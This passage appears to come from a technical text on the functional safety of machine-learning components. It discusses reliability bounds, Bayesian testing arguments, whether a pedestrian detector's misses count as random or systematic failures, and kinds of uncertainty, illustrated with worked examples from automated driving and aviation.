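A small network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the extra term is about 10.5. The bound then gives no information, because an error rate can never exceed 1. To bring the term down to 0.1, the developers would need over a billion images. If they had instead fixed the network in advance and tested it on 100,000 fresh images, the term would be 0.004 at 95 percent confidence.

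The bound is so loose because it allows for every function that training could have chosen, including ones that memorise the images and fail on everything else. Kaindl and Kramer report that the classical bounds, which measure the size of $H$ in more refined ways, also don't work for deep networks, even though these networks often generalise very well.

Newer bounds are based on the specific function that training found. One approach relies on the fact that trained networks can often be compressed. If developers could describe the million weights with 10,000 numbers of 8 bits each and no loss of accuracy, the extra term would fall from 10.5 to about 0.53, which is much better but still useless for a braking function. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer found that the best compression-based bound was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. It tended to rank models in the right order,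 however, so they suggested using such bounds to choose between candidate models. The bounds also assume that the training data and the traffic follow the same distribution, so even a tight bound for region A would give no information about region B.

### Weighing small regions of the input space

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a method for learned components that uses the operational profile and also accounts for their sensitivity to small changes. An ordinary test checks one point for each image. Their method checks the neighbourhood of the point as well:

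1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one correct answer.
2. Estimate from the data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how often the model gives the wrong answer.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products.

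The calculation is the same as for the traffic mixes, but it uses thousands of small cells instead of three conditions. In their main example, the inputs are points in a square, which the researchers divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over the cells was 0.0030, but weighting each cell by how common its inputs were gave 0.0049, because the model's mistakes lay where inputs were common. The error rate on an ordinary test set was 0.0180.

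On images, the estimates were higher than the test errors. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the test error was 0.024 and the estimate was 0.037. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 0.085 and 0.234. A model that classifies a photograph correctly may fail on slightly altered versions of it, and the ordinary test doesn't measure those failures. How far the higher figure applies in practice depends on whether real disturbances resemble the random ones used for the estimate.

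These image results come with large simplifications. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values per image, so the researchers compressed each image to 8 or 16 values. They also examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the photographs took about 43 hours of computing. The researchers left out the variance, so the image estimates have no confidence limits.

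Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that engineers could examine only the cells that make up 99 percent of the profile and assume that the model always fails in the rest. That assumption would add 0.01 to the estimate for the pedestrian detector, which is more than its whole probability of failure in region A. The unexamined 1 percent could also be the rainy nights. For cells with no labelled example, the method takes a majority vote of the model's own outputs as the correct answer. If the detector misses everyone in such a cell, the vote labels the cell as free of pedestrians and the method records no failures there. The researchers acknowledge that treating the vote as correct is a strong assumption wherever a model performs very badly.

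Dong and colleagues extended the method to make it more practical and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

### Starting from a cautious belief

Engineers usually know something about a detector before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the detector's probability of failure, and update it with the test results. But nobody has a detailed enough opinion to specify the whole distribution, so engineers often use a standard one, such as one that treats all values as equally likely. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this adds unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent.

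Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only what they are prepared to defend, for example that they are 90 percent confident that the probability of failure is at most $10^{-4}$. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

In this example, one can find the worst curve by reasoning. Call the stated confidence $\theta$, the value it refers to $\varepsilon$, and the value to be claimed $p$, here 0.001. The least favourable place for the 90 percent is exactly at $\varepsilon$, because a detector there is the least likely of the good ones to pass the tests. The least favourable place for the other 10 percent is just above $p$, where the claim is false but the detector still has the best chance of passing. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

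$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

To reach 95 percent confidence, the engineers need 830 failure-free tests instead of the 2,995 required by the ordinary calculation, which assumes no prior knowledge. If their initial confidence is only 50 percent, they need 3,270, so a weak prior belief doesn't save any testing under this method.

Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues applied a variant of the method to self-driving cars. Road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to show that accidents are very rare, but they argued that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount.

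The gain is not guaranteed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines a claim of at most 8.72 deaths per billion miles, taken from an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The RAND study called for 4.97 billion miles of driving, over which cars with exactly this death rate would be expected to kill about 43 people. The 2020 paper therefore assumed 43 deaths and compared several statistical methods, all of which required a prohibitive number of miles. The conservative method required more miles than RAND's calculation, which the paper defends as in the interest of public safety.

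*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* notes that published versions of the method assume independent tests and a constant operational profile, and describes changes in the profile as a major challenge. For example, a prior based on dry summer roads must be re-examined before it is used for a wet winter.

The prior also needs evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues hope to supply some with their cell-by-cell estimates. Another source is a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful detectors, this is 11/12, or about 92 percent, and the required number of failure-free tests falls to 607. But this assumes that the new detector is similar to the old ones, and that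 each of the ten had a probability of failure of at most $10^{-4}$. Showing that bound by testing, at 95 percent confidence, would have taken about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure for each detector.

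## Whether failures of learned components are random or systematic

Under IEC 61508, engineers handle random hardware failures by calculating failure rates and adding redundant hardware, and systematic failures by following a strict development process. When a learned component fails to detect a person in a dark coat, the failure fits neither treatment well, because nothing broke but engineers can measure how often such misses occur. Some engineers call these failures systematic, some treat them like random ones, and others want a third class.

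### The case for calling them systematic

The IEC definitions classify failures by their cause. A race condition causes failures at irregular intervals, but they still count as systematic because only a change to the code can eliminate them. A detector's failure to recognise a pedestrian is easier to classify as systematic, because the detector repeats the miss whenever it gets the same images. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Jones (2019) wrote that learned models "are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as expected.

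The definition also allows for the remedies that machine learning needs. In the wording reproduced in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), only a modification of the design, manufacturing process, procedures, documentation "or other relevant factors" can eliminate a systematic failure. Collecting images at dusk and retraining the detector are modifications of this kind, whereas replacing the camera or the processor would not correct the miss.

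SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, take this position in a joint draft on machine learning. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified for use, or incorrect and not qualified. They treat the sensors, graphics processors and memory that support it as hardware that can fail randomly.

Classifying a missed detection as a systematic failure is useful because it directs engineers' attention to the requirements, data and training, where somebody could have prevented the miss. It also discourages them from relying on redundant copies of the same detector for safety.

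The difficulty is in defining "correct". If every wrong output counts, a detector that fails in 4 of 1,000 encounters is incorrect, and no detector would qualify as correct. The same slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A correct model can therefore only mean one that stays within an accepted share of errors, and engineers who check that share are measuring a failure rate.

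### Hunter, Ladkin and the rounding errors

Hunter (2019) argued in the same thread that it was too early to dismiss these failures as merely systematic. He agreed that they meet one part of the definition, because they are related in a deterministic way to a cause, which he identified as the learning process, the environment and the data. He was less sure that a change of design or manufacturing could eliminate them. He thought this depended partly on whether developers lock the model after validating it or let it continue to learn and acquire more systematic faults.

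Ladkin (2019) questioned the part that Hunter had accepted. He pointed out that networks perform trillions of floating-point calculations and wrote, "I doubt we can determine the effect of rounding errors." If rounding breaks the deterministic link between cause and failure, the failure is not systematic in the standard's sense. Hunter replied but did not return to this point.

The argument fails if the order of operations is fixed. Rounding follows a rule, so even a trillion additions in the same order give the same result every time. Ladkin may have meant that nobody can work out the combined effect in advance, which is true. But the definition of a systematic failure requires only that the failure be tied to a cause, and according to its notes, people can't accurately predict such failures.

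If the order of calculations changes, for instance because a busy processor groups images differently, rounding can push a borderline detection across the threshold. This variation still has a cause in the design, and developers can remove it by fixing the order, so it is systematic by the IEC definition, as a race condition is.

Ladkin's doubt applies more strongly to training. Rounding and the seed influence which weights a training run produces, and in the earlier example, 60 of 100 detectors trained on the same images found the person. A shortage of dusk images therefore made the miss more likely but did not determine it. The miss is deterministically related only to the stored weights, or to the complete training run with its seed and hardware. Calling the miss systematic and naming the data as its cause stretches the definition a little.

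Ladkin recalled that NASA had once seen some hope of analysing static networks mathematically but no hope of analysing those that keep learning in use, although the adaptive networks had worked best. The SAE and EUROCAE draft avoids this problem by covering only models that do not adapt.

### The case for failure rates

Engineers who leave the detector out of a reliability calculation in effect give it a failure rate of zero. In region A, the detector fails in 0.0038 of encounters. If a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 100 hours, the detector fails 3.8 times in 100,000 hours. That is 380 times as often as a sensor that breaks once in ten million hours. A calculation restricted to worn-out hardware would count the sensor's failures but omit the detector's.

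Pai shows how to include it, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability $p$, the probability of failure is

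$$P(\text{sign overlooked}) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

With $p = 0.1$, the result is 0.00005, below the limit of 0.0002. The result reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the detector to miss at most 10 percent of images, which testers can check on an ordinary test set.

He then places the component's failure beside hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine to cause a system failure. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice, which includes only hardware failures with their rates. The event in the tree stands for insufficient performance rather than wear, and he treats it mathematically as random because the inputs arrive at random.

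The formula treats the 12 images as independent. Pai concedes that they are not, because successive images show the same scene. If the detector misses either all 12 images of a sign or none, a miss rate of 10 percent per image means that it overlooks a sign in one operation out of ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai defends the formula on the grounds that he uses it to set requirements, not to prove that a component meets them. Engineers must prove that with real, correlated sequences of images. He also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, so any component that meets the requirements also meets the safety target. This argument holds only if engineers test the limit per taxi operation directly, because meeting the requirement per image does not guarantee meeting that limit, as the factor of 500 shows.

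### The dispute in aviation

In a message to the System Safety list, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that the SAE and EUROCAE committees were arguing over whether a learned model has failure modes (distinct ways of failing) and failure rates. Opinion had divided the same way over conventional software. He also accused the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) of contradicting itself, because its draft concept paper on machine learning accepted failure modes and rates for models while the agency held that software has neither.

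Pai's 2025 paper describes how aircraft certification treats hardware and software differently. Hardware has to meet numerical limits on the probability of failure. The guidelines for software deliberately avoid such probabilities and instead prescribe a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be and rises with the severity of a possible failure.

The charge is sound in principle. The argument for assigning a probability of failure to a fixed model comes from work on conventional software, so anyone who accepts it for one should accept it for the other.

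Asking for a failure rate for learned components but not for conventional software may be defensible on practical grounds. Programmers try to correct every fault they find in critical code, and the remaining failures may be too rare to measure in any feasible test. For a learned component with a failure rate like 0.0038, a few thousand encounters are enough for a rough estimate. A regulator could reasonably ask for a number where developers can obtain one and rely on rigour where they can't. But it would then have to drop the claim that software has no failure rate and say that the rate is usually unmeasurable.

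One objective in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is relevant to the charge but does not settle it. It requires developers to record the safety requirements for each "AI/ML constituent" and gives performance, reliability and resilience as examples. The SAE and EUROCAE draft describes such a constituent as one or more models together with their data processing, implemented in hardware, software or both. If EASA means the same, a reliability requirement could concern the hardware alone. Pai (2025) cites Issue 2 as proposing to link numerical safety objectives to model performance, but complains that it does not clarify how.

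Both sets of rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed the following March, and EASA had not yet responded to them when the article appeared. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a new version of the concept paper that also covers reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

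The SAE and EUROCAE document is late. In August 2025 the committees were working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will go no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of five grades, so it will not cover the functions whose failure would be most severe.

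The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. This description is odd because the group's own slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. The draft covers only models that stay fixed in use, and such models can be strictly deterministic.

### The case for a further class

A class of failures is useful to engineers if its members need the same treatment. The treatment for random failures does not suit the pedestrian detector, because its failure rate changes with the traffic and a spare copy makes the same mistakes. The treatment for systematic failures does not suit it either, because nobody can write a complete specification to check it against, or remove every fault. The detector needs a limit on misses, monitoring for changes in its operational profile, and new training data when it exceeds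 the limit, so there is good reason to put such failures in a class of their own.

ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to cars, lists output insufficiencies alongside systematic and random hardware errors. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Denney and Pai, categorises the ways learned components can contribute to hazards. Engineers can use a scheme of this kind without first deciding whether a mistake was random or systematic, because it classifies the mistake by its consequences.

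ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance on using AI in safety functions, stays closer to IEC 61508. It keeps the two existing classes of failure and repeats the definition of systematic failure. According to the report, functional safety dealt mainly with random hardware failures until programmable systems arrived, and then shifted towards systematic failures in design and development.

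The report nevertheless finds that the established measures against systematic failures need additions, because developers derive learned functions more from data and less from a specification. One annex covers how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. For technology whose compliance with existing standards can't be shown directly, the report divides the realisation into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for them. It also analyses failures of the training process, which fits the idea that the fault arises during training.

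The report lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" and a "non-predictable nature" among the problems of verification. These terms describe the obstacles more exactly than "non-deterministic" does, since a strictly deterministic model can also lack a specification and produce unpredictable outputs. The report covers vulnerability to random hardware failures under a separate heading. On the whole, it treats the new problems as a reason to extend the methods for systematic failures and does not add a third class of failure. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements.

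Proponents of a further class also have to explain why it should depend on machine learning. Suppose a programmer writes a radar routine that ignores weak reflections so that the car does not brake for drink cans. The routine will also ignore some pedestrians, even though nothing is broken, and lowering the threshold would reduce these misses only by causing more false alarms. Engineers would have to treat this routine much like the detector, although nobody trained it. The failures of both have a cause that only a design change can remove, so the proposed class looks more like a subdivision of systematic failures than an alternative to them.

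### Three tests on the missed pedestrian

Three questions distinguish random from systematic failures better than the definitions do. Does the failure recur when a healthy unit gets the same input? Does removing it require a design change? Does a second identical copy help?

| Failure | Recurs on a healthy unit | Needs a change of design | Second identical copy helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken solder joint in a camera | No | No, a new part is enough | Yes |
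| Number conversion on Ariane 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Race condition | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Person in the dark coat | Yes | Yes, usually retraining | No |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | No | No, reloading is enough | Yes |

Rerunning the images on a healthy unit matters because broken hardware can also produce repeatable failures. A damaged memory cell may corrupt the same weight on every run, and engineers who rerun the images only in the affected car would see the miss repeat.

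The answer on redesign is the least clear. Retraining may remove this miss but create others, so Hunter was right to ask whether developers can eliminate such failures. However, the IEC definition concerns a failure with a certain cause and does not require that developers can eliminate all of a product's failures. Bug fixes in hand-written programs can also introduce new faults.

The test with a second copy gives an exact answer. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, the term $F(x)$ now appears twice, once for each copy. Two identical deterministic copies that receive the same input therefore both fail with probability

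$$\sum_x p(x)\,F(x)\,F(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,F(x) \;=\; 0.0038$$

because $F(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and neither number changes when squared. The second copy has gained nothing. If engineers treated the copies like two independent pieces of hardware, they would multiply the probabilities and get $0.0038^2$, or about 0.000014. Their estimate would be too low by a factor of about 260. A third or a tenth copy would make the estimate look better still and leave the car exactly as dangerous.

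A copy of the network with its own camera receives slightly different images. It might detect a person whom the first network narrowly missed with a score of 0.49, but it would probably also miss a person who scored 0.31 in the same dusk. A different kind of sensor or a differently trained network may do better, depending on how often it fails at the same time as the first network.

An identical copy can still help detect hardware faults. If the computation is repeatable and both copies receive the same image but produce different results, the hardware of one of them has probably malfunctioned.

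### Bit flips

The clearest random failures in a learned component come from the memory and processor it runs on. Radiation or a failing memory cell can unpredictably flip a stored bit. Engineers normally count these flips as random hardware failures, although "physical degradation" is a slightly awkward description because radiation can flip a bit without damaging the cell.

How much a flip matters depends on which bit it hits. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds a number's sign, 8 hold its exponent and 23 its fraction. Take a weight of 0.5:

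- A flip of the lowest fraction bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which has practically no effect.
- A flip of the sign bit turns it into −0.5.
- A flip of the highest exponent bit turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

If a bit flip makes a stored weight enormous, that weight could dominate the calculation and make the detector report pedestrians everywhere or nowhere until someone reloads the weights. A flip in an intermediate result is usually less serious, because the processor recalculates that value for the next image, and the tracker can compensate for one spoiled image in 60.

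Suppose the memory that holds the weights suffers one flip in 100,000 hours, and only flips of the highest exponent bit, one bit in 32, are dangerous. A dangerous flip then occurs about once in 3.2 million hours. If there is one encounter in region A every 100 hours, the detector's ordinary failures there occur about once in 26,000 hours. Under these assumptions, random hardware failures of the memory account for less than one percent of the total.

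Engineers can handle bit flips with the usual hardware methods, such as memory that corrects single-bit errors or regular checks of the stored weights against a checksum, a short number computed from the original weights. Design choices can also limit the damage from a flip. For example, if developers store the weights as 8-bit integers, no single flip can move a weight by more than half of its range.

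None of these precautions would have helped the person in the dark coat, since the memory held exactly the weights that training had produced.

### Where the classification changes the work

The distinction matters most in practice when choosing a backup. An engineer who takes "random" to mean that failures are independent installs a second copy of the component, while one who recognises that both copies can fail from the same cause looks for another way to detect people, such as radar.

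The repair differs too. After a random hardware failure, a garage replaces a part in one car. After the missed pedestrian, replacing the camera would not fix the weakness, which the other million cars with the same weights share. All of them might encounter a shared weakness at once on the first snowy evening of winter. The maker therefore needs a way to restrict the function or update the detector across the whole fleet.

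Khlaaf thinks that measuring software through random failures distracts engineers from design problems, whereas Pai wants the failure probability included in the system calculation. Omitting it can hide the largest risk, as the comparison with the sensor shows, but including it can do harm if engineers forget that it holds only for one operational profile, or multiply it across copies as if they failed independently. The evidence favours including the probability with these restrictions, because stating them is easier than noticing a missing contribution.

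Much of the remaining dispute is about terminology. One engineer may call a detector's misses systematic failures with a measured probability, while another may call them output insufficiencies. The choice of term makes no practical difference if both engineers set the same limit on misses, reject an identical detector as a backup, and retrain the detector when it exceeds the limit.

The label given to a component can still matter because it can determine which rules apply. Under the existing aviation guidelines, if a component is called software, its developers must show that they followed a rigorous process, but they need not give a probability of failure. The SAE and EUROCAE draft keeps the label and adds performance thresholds, so developers would have to show both that they followed a rigorous process and that the component meets the thresholds.

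## The kinds of uncertainty behind a wrong output

When engineers trace a missed pedestrian back through the weights, the training data and the requirements, they find several possible faults and no single part to repair. Many of them therefore describe the problem as uncertainty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) quotes a definition of uncertainty as "any deviation from the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge of the relevant system". Under this definition, uncertainty concerns what people know, so engineers can be very uncertain about a strictly deterministic detector.

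Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that engineers used to ask how each part could malfunction, through worn hardware or a design fault, and how the malfunction would spread through the system. To answer this, they had to know what each part was supposed to do. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, consider it infeasible to specify an automated car completely. They treat uncertainty as a threat to dependability alongside the chain of fault, error and failure, and trace it to inaccurate or wrong models. A model, in their sense, is any picture of the world that developers work from, such as an equation, a diagram or an idea in someone's head.

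In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban also points out that if a network turns raw input directly into a final output, engineers can detect faults while it runs only by checking whether the component is still online. Serban calls the total uncertainty that learned components bring into a system "inherent uncertainty" and wants to contain it through the design of the surrounding software.

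### Glare, and a wheelchair user at noon

Engineers usually distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation or ambiguity that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or better models could reduce it.

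Suppose that low sun turns part of the camera image white, and that a pedestrian is standing behind the white patch in 30 of every 100 such images. The pixels are the same either way, so no detector can distinguish the 30 from the 70. If $p$ is the probability that such an image contains a pedestrian, the lowest possible error rate for a yes-or-no answer is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, here 30 percent. This uncertainty is aleatoric because a million more images of glare would let the detector estimate the 30 percent more exactly, but not identify which images contain a pedestrian. Always answering "no pedestrian" would give the fewest errors, but it would be dangerous because a car should slow down when there is a 30 percent chance of a person ahead.

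Now suppose a wheelchair user crosses the road at noon. The image is sharp, and anyone would see a person in it. The detector gives a score of 0.2 because its training images included no wheelchair users. The developers could probably correct this by adding such images, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the system measures. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, notes that developers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice by measuring additional features. A radar, for example, might detect some of the people behind the glare. But according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), an extra feature raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same number of examples must cover a larger space. To reduce it, the developers would need recordings of radar and camera together in all kinds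 of weather.

Gansch and Adee also argue that whether a system counts as deterministic depends partly on the choice of model. In their example, a universe contains only two planets. An astronomer could predict the planets' positions from Newton's laws, or record where they tend to be and give probabilities, and both models would be valid. Similarly, an engineer can describe a frozen detector by its weights, which fix every output, or by its miss rate.

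Safety engineers sometimes use "aleatoric" more broadly than machine-learning engineers do. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies it to a pedestrian appearing unpredictably in the lane and to brakes failing, neither of which depends on what a detector can read from an image. When an engineer calls a risk aleatoric, colleagues may need to ask whether the engineer means randomness in the traffic or in the image data.

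### Categories missing from the model

Gansch and Adee add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, in which the model of the world lacks something relevant and nobody knows it is missing. In their example universe, the two known planets depart from their predicted paths because there is a third planet. More exact measurements of the two known planets would not have corrected the model, because it allowed for only two.

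Gansch and Adee's driving example is a camera system whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians. The next object is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3, and something unknown with probability 0.1. The randomness in which object appears next is aleatoric uncertainty. For each car or pedestrian, they also set aside a probability of 0.05 because they are unsure how well the system tells the two apart, which is epistemic uncertainty. The "unknown" category represents ontological uncertainty. The system reports nothing for 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians but for 70 percent of unknown objects. All these figures are illustrative, and the 0.1 can hardly be more than a guess, because a kind of object is no longer unknown once someone has counted it.

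The moose in the earlier example was a case of ontological uncertainty, because nobody had thought of moose. Missing the wheelchair user was a case of epistemic uncertainty if the developers knew that wheelchair users exist but lacked images of them. But if the labelling instructions defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the category itself was wrong, and the miss is hard to classify. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty whether it is correct at all. They add that people can tell the two apart subjectively by how much a new observation surprises them, though this varies between people, since a moose would surprise a developer in Madrid more than one in Stockholm.

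Gansch and Adee distinguish epistemic from ontological uncertainty because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by observing more and refining the existing model. To reduce ontological uncertainty, they have to study the domain more thoroughly and extend the model. Gansch and Adee doubt that a car can be built to tolerate ontological uncertainty, since designers can only build in what they know. They prefer to monitor cars already on the road for surprises. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because a car with radar could still stop for a moose that nobody had foreseen.

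### Three parts of an error rate

Statistical learning theory offers a way to divide up the error itself. Bensalem and colleagues split the expected error of a network, weighted by its operational profile, into three parts. Let $R(h)$ be the share of wrong outputs from a function $h$, $\hat h$ the trained detector, $H$ the set of functions that its architecture can represent with different weights, and $R^*$ the lowest error that any function could reach with the same input. Then

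$$R(\hat h) \;=\; \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{Bayes error}} + \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Suppose the detector only has to say whether an image contains a pedestrian, and it is wrong for 5 percent of images. With invented figures, the split might be

$$5\% = 2.5\% + 1\% + 1.5\%$$

The Bayes error of 2.5 percent might have two sources. If glare spoils 5 percent of images and hides a person in 30 percent of those, even the best possible detector is wrong for 1.5 percent of images. Disputed labels, such as those for children on scooters, could account for the other 1 percent. Training cannot reduce the Bayes error, but Bensalem and colleagues note that developers can reduce it when they collect and prepare the data. A clear labelling rule for scooters and a radar would both help. If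 the radar revealed two thirds of the people hidden by glare, the error from glare would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

The approximation error of 1 percent remains even with the best weights the architecture allows, so the developers can reduce it only by changing the architecture, for instance by adding layers. The estimation error of 1.5 percent arises because training did not find those weights. More images or a better training procedure would reduce it.

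Reducing one of these two parts tends to increase the other. A larger network can represent more functions, but developers need more data to find a good one among them. In the example, a larger network trained on the same images might lower the approximation error to 0.4 percent but raise the estimation error to 2.3 percent. The total would then be 5.2 percent, slightly worse than before.

An ordinary test shows only the total error of 5 percent, so developers have to infer the parts. If they double the training images and the error falls to 4.4 percent, the estimation error was probably at least 0.6 percentage points, allowing for variation between training runs. If people are wrong on only 3 percent of the same images, the Bayes error is at most 3 percent, so at least 2 percentage points of the detector's error are avoidable without a new sensor.

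Bensalem and colleagues attribute the Bayes error to aleatoric uncertainty and the other two parts to epistemic uncertainty. The formula has no term for ontological uncertainty because it assumes a fixed list of correct labels. The split also holds for only one operational profile, so the figures change with the traffic.

### Model fit, data quality and scope

An engineer deciding what to test next may find the scheme that Kläs and his colleague Vollmer proposed in 2018 more practical. Kläs describes it in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018). The scheme divides uncertainty by source into model fit, data quality and scope compliance. Model fit covers the errors that a model makes under good conditions. Data quality covers the additional errors it makes when the input is poor. Scope compliance covers the possibility that the model is working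 outside the conditions for which its developers trained and tested it.

Three missed pedestrians can be sorted as follows:

| Missed pedestrian | Class | What engineers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person in ordinary clothes at noon, in clear view, with a score of 0.45 | Model fit | The miss rate on good images |
| A person behind glare | Data quality | How much the miss rate rises as images get worse |
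| The wheelchair user, if no such person appears in the training or test images | Scope compliance | How likely the car is to meet people or conditions that the data do not cover |

Engineers can combine the measurements. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of people in good images and 12 percent in poor ones, and a tenth of the test images are poor. The overall miss rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$, of which 1 percentage point is due to data quality. If 1 percent of the people on the road fall outside the scope, and the engineers cautiously assume that the detector misses them all, the rate rises to about 4 percent.

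Kläs illustrates scope with traffic signs. A model tested on German signs is outside its scope on an American road, and a car could detect this by monitoring known limits such as its location. The scope can also become outdated even if the car never leaves Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

The scheme does not match the aleatoric-epistemic split. Fog is a data-quality problem, but if the detector fails in light fog only because it was trained on clear days, its developers can reduce the uncertainty by adding training images taken in fog. The classes can also overlap. The person in the dark coat belongs under data quality if the test images included enough dusk scenes to measure the effect of weak light, and under scope compliance if they included none.

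### From the street to the safety argument

Burton and Herd trace uncertainty from a car's environment to the decision about whether the car is safe enough. City traffic is too complex and unpredictable to model completely, and the car observes it through imperfect sensors. Rueß and Burton cite lens flare in a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. The technical system then interprets these observations using models that are also incomplete.

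Tests give engineers limited information about the detector, much as sensors give the car limited information about the street. Engineers can calculate a failure rate from the tests, but they don't know exactly how far it is from the rate on the road. This leads to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence in the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe (the assurance argument).

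Burton and Herd grade this uncertainty on a scale adapted from the work of Dow. For the pedestrian detector, the first four levels might look like this:

1. Chance itself makes the next encounter unpredictable, even if the engineers know all the probabilities.
2. A finite number of tests leaves a margin of error, hence the 95 percent confidence after 2,995 encounters without a failure.
3. The evidence may be incomplete or beside the point, for example if the recorded encounters do not resemble those in real traffic.
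4. The engineers may not understand the situation well enough to judge the evidence, for example because they have not settled what counts as a pedestrian.

The 95 percent figure at level 2 depends on assumptions that belong to levels 3 and 4, where engineers increasingly have to rely on judgement. More tests of the same kind narrow the margin of error but do little to support those assumptions. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, which avoids the question of what counts as a pedestrian.

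They think a convincing argument may be possible if engineers have a good understanding of either the environment and task or the system's behaviour. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods. They do not say how much uncertainty is too much, but a large neural network in unrestricted city traffic seems to involve high uncertainty in both. They advise starting with simpler conditions and lifting the restrictions as evidence from use accumulates.

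### Uncertainty that any driver would face

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this uncertainty arises because developers cannot foresee every situation in the open world, so an automated car would face it with or without machine learning.

In their hypothetical case, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazard arises because the car is driving too fast to stop, and the underlying insufficiency is that nobody specified how it should treat hidden areas that may contain people. A hand-written program would have the same problem, and so would a human driver who had never considered such areas. If the person appears 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour cannot stop in time even with perfect detection, because braking takes 13.8 metres, as calculated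 earlier. At 30 kilometres per hour, braking takes about 5 metres, which leaves 0.6 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes.

Nolte and colleagues still see problems specific to learned components, which are opaque, sensitive to small changes in input, and dependent on the labels and coverage of a data set. In the parked-car case, the developers would have to turn the new requirement into training data by labelling hidden areas in the images.

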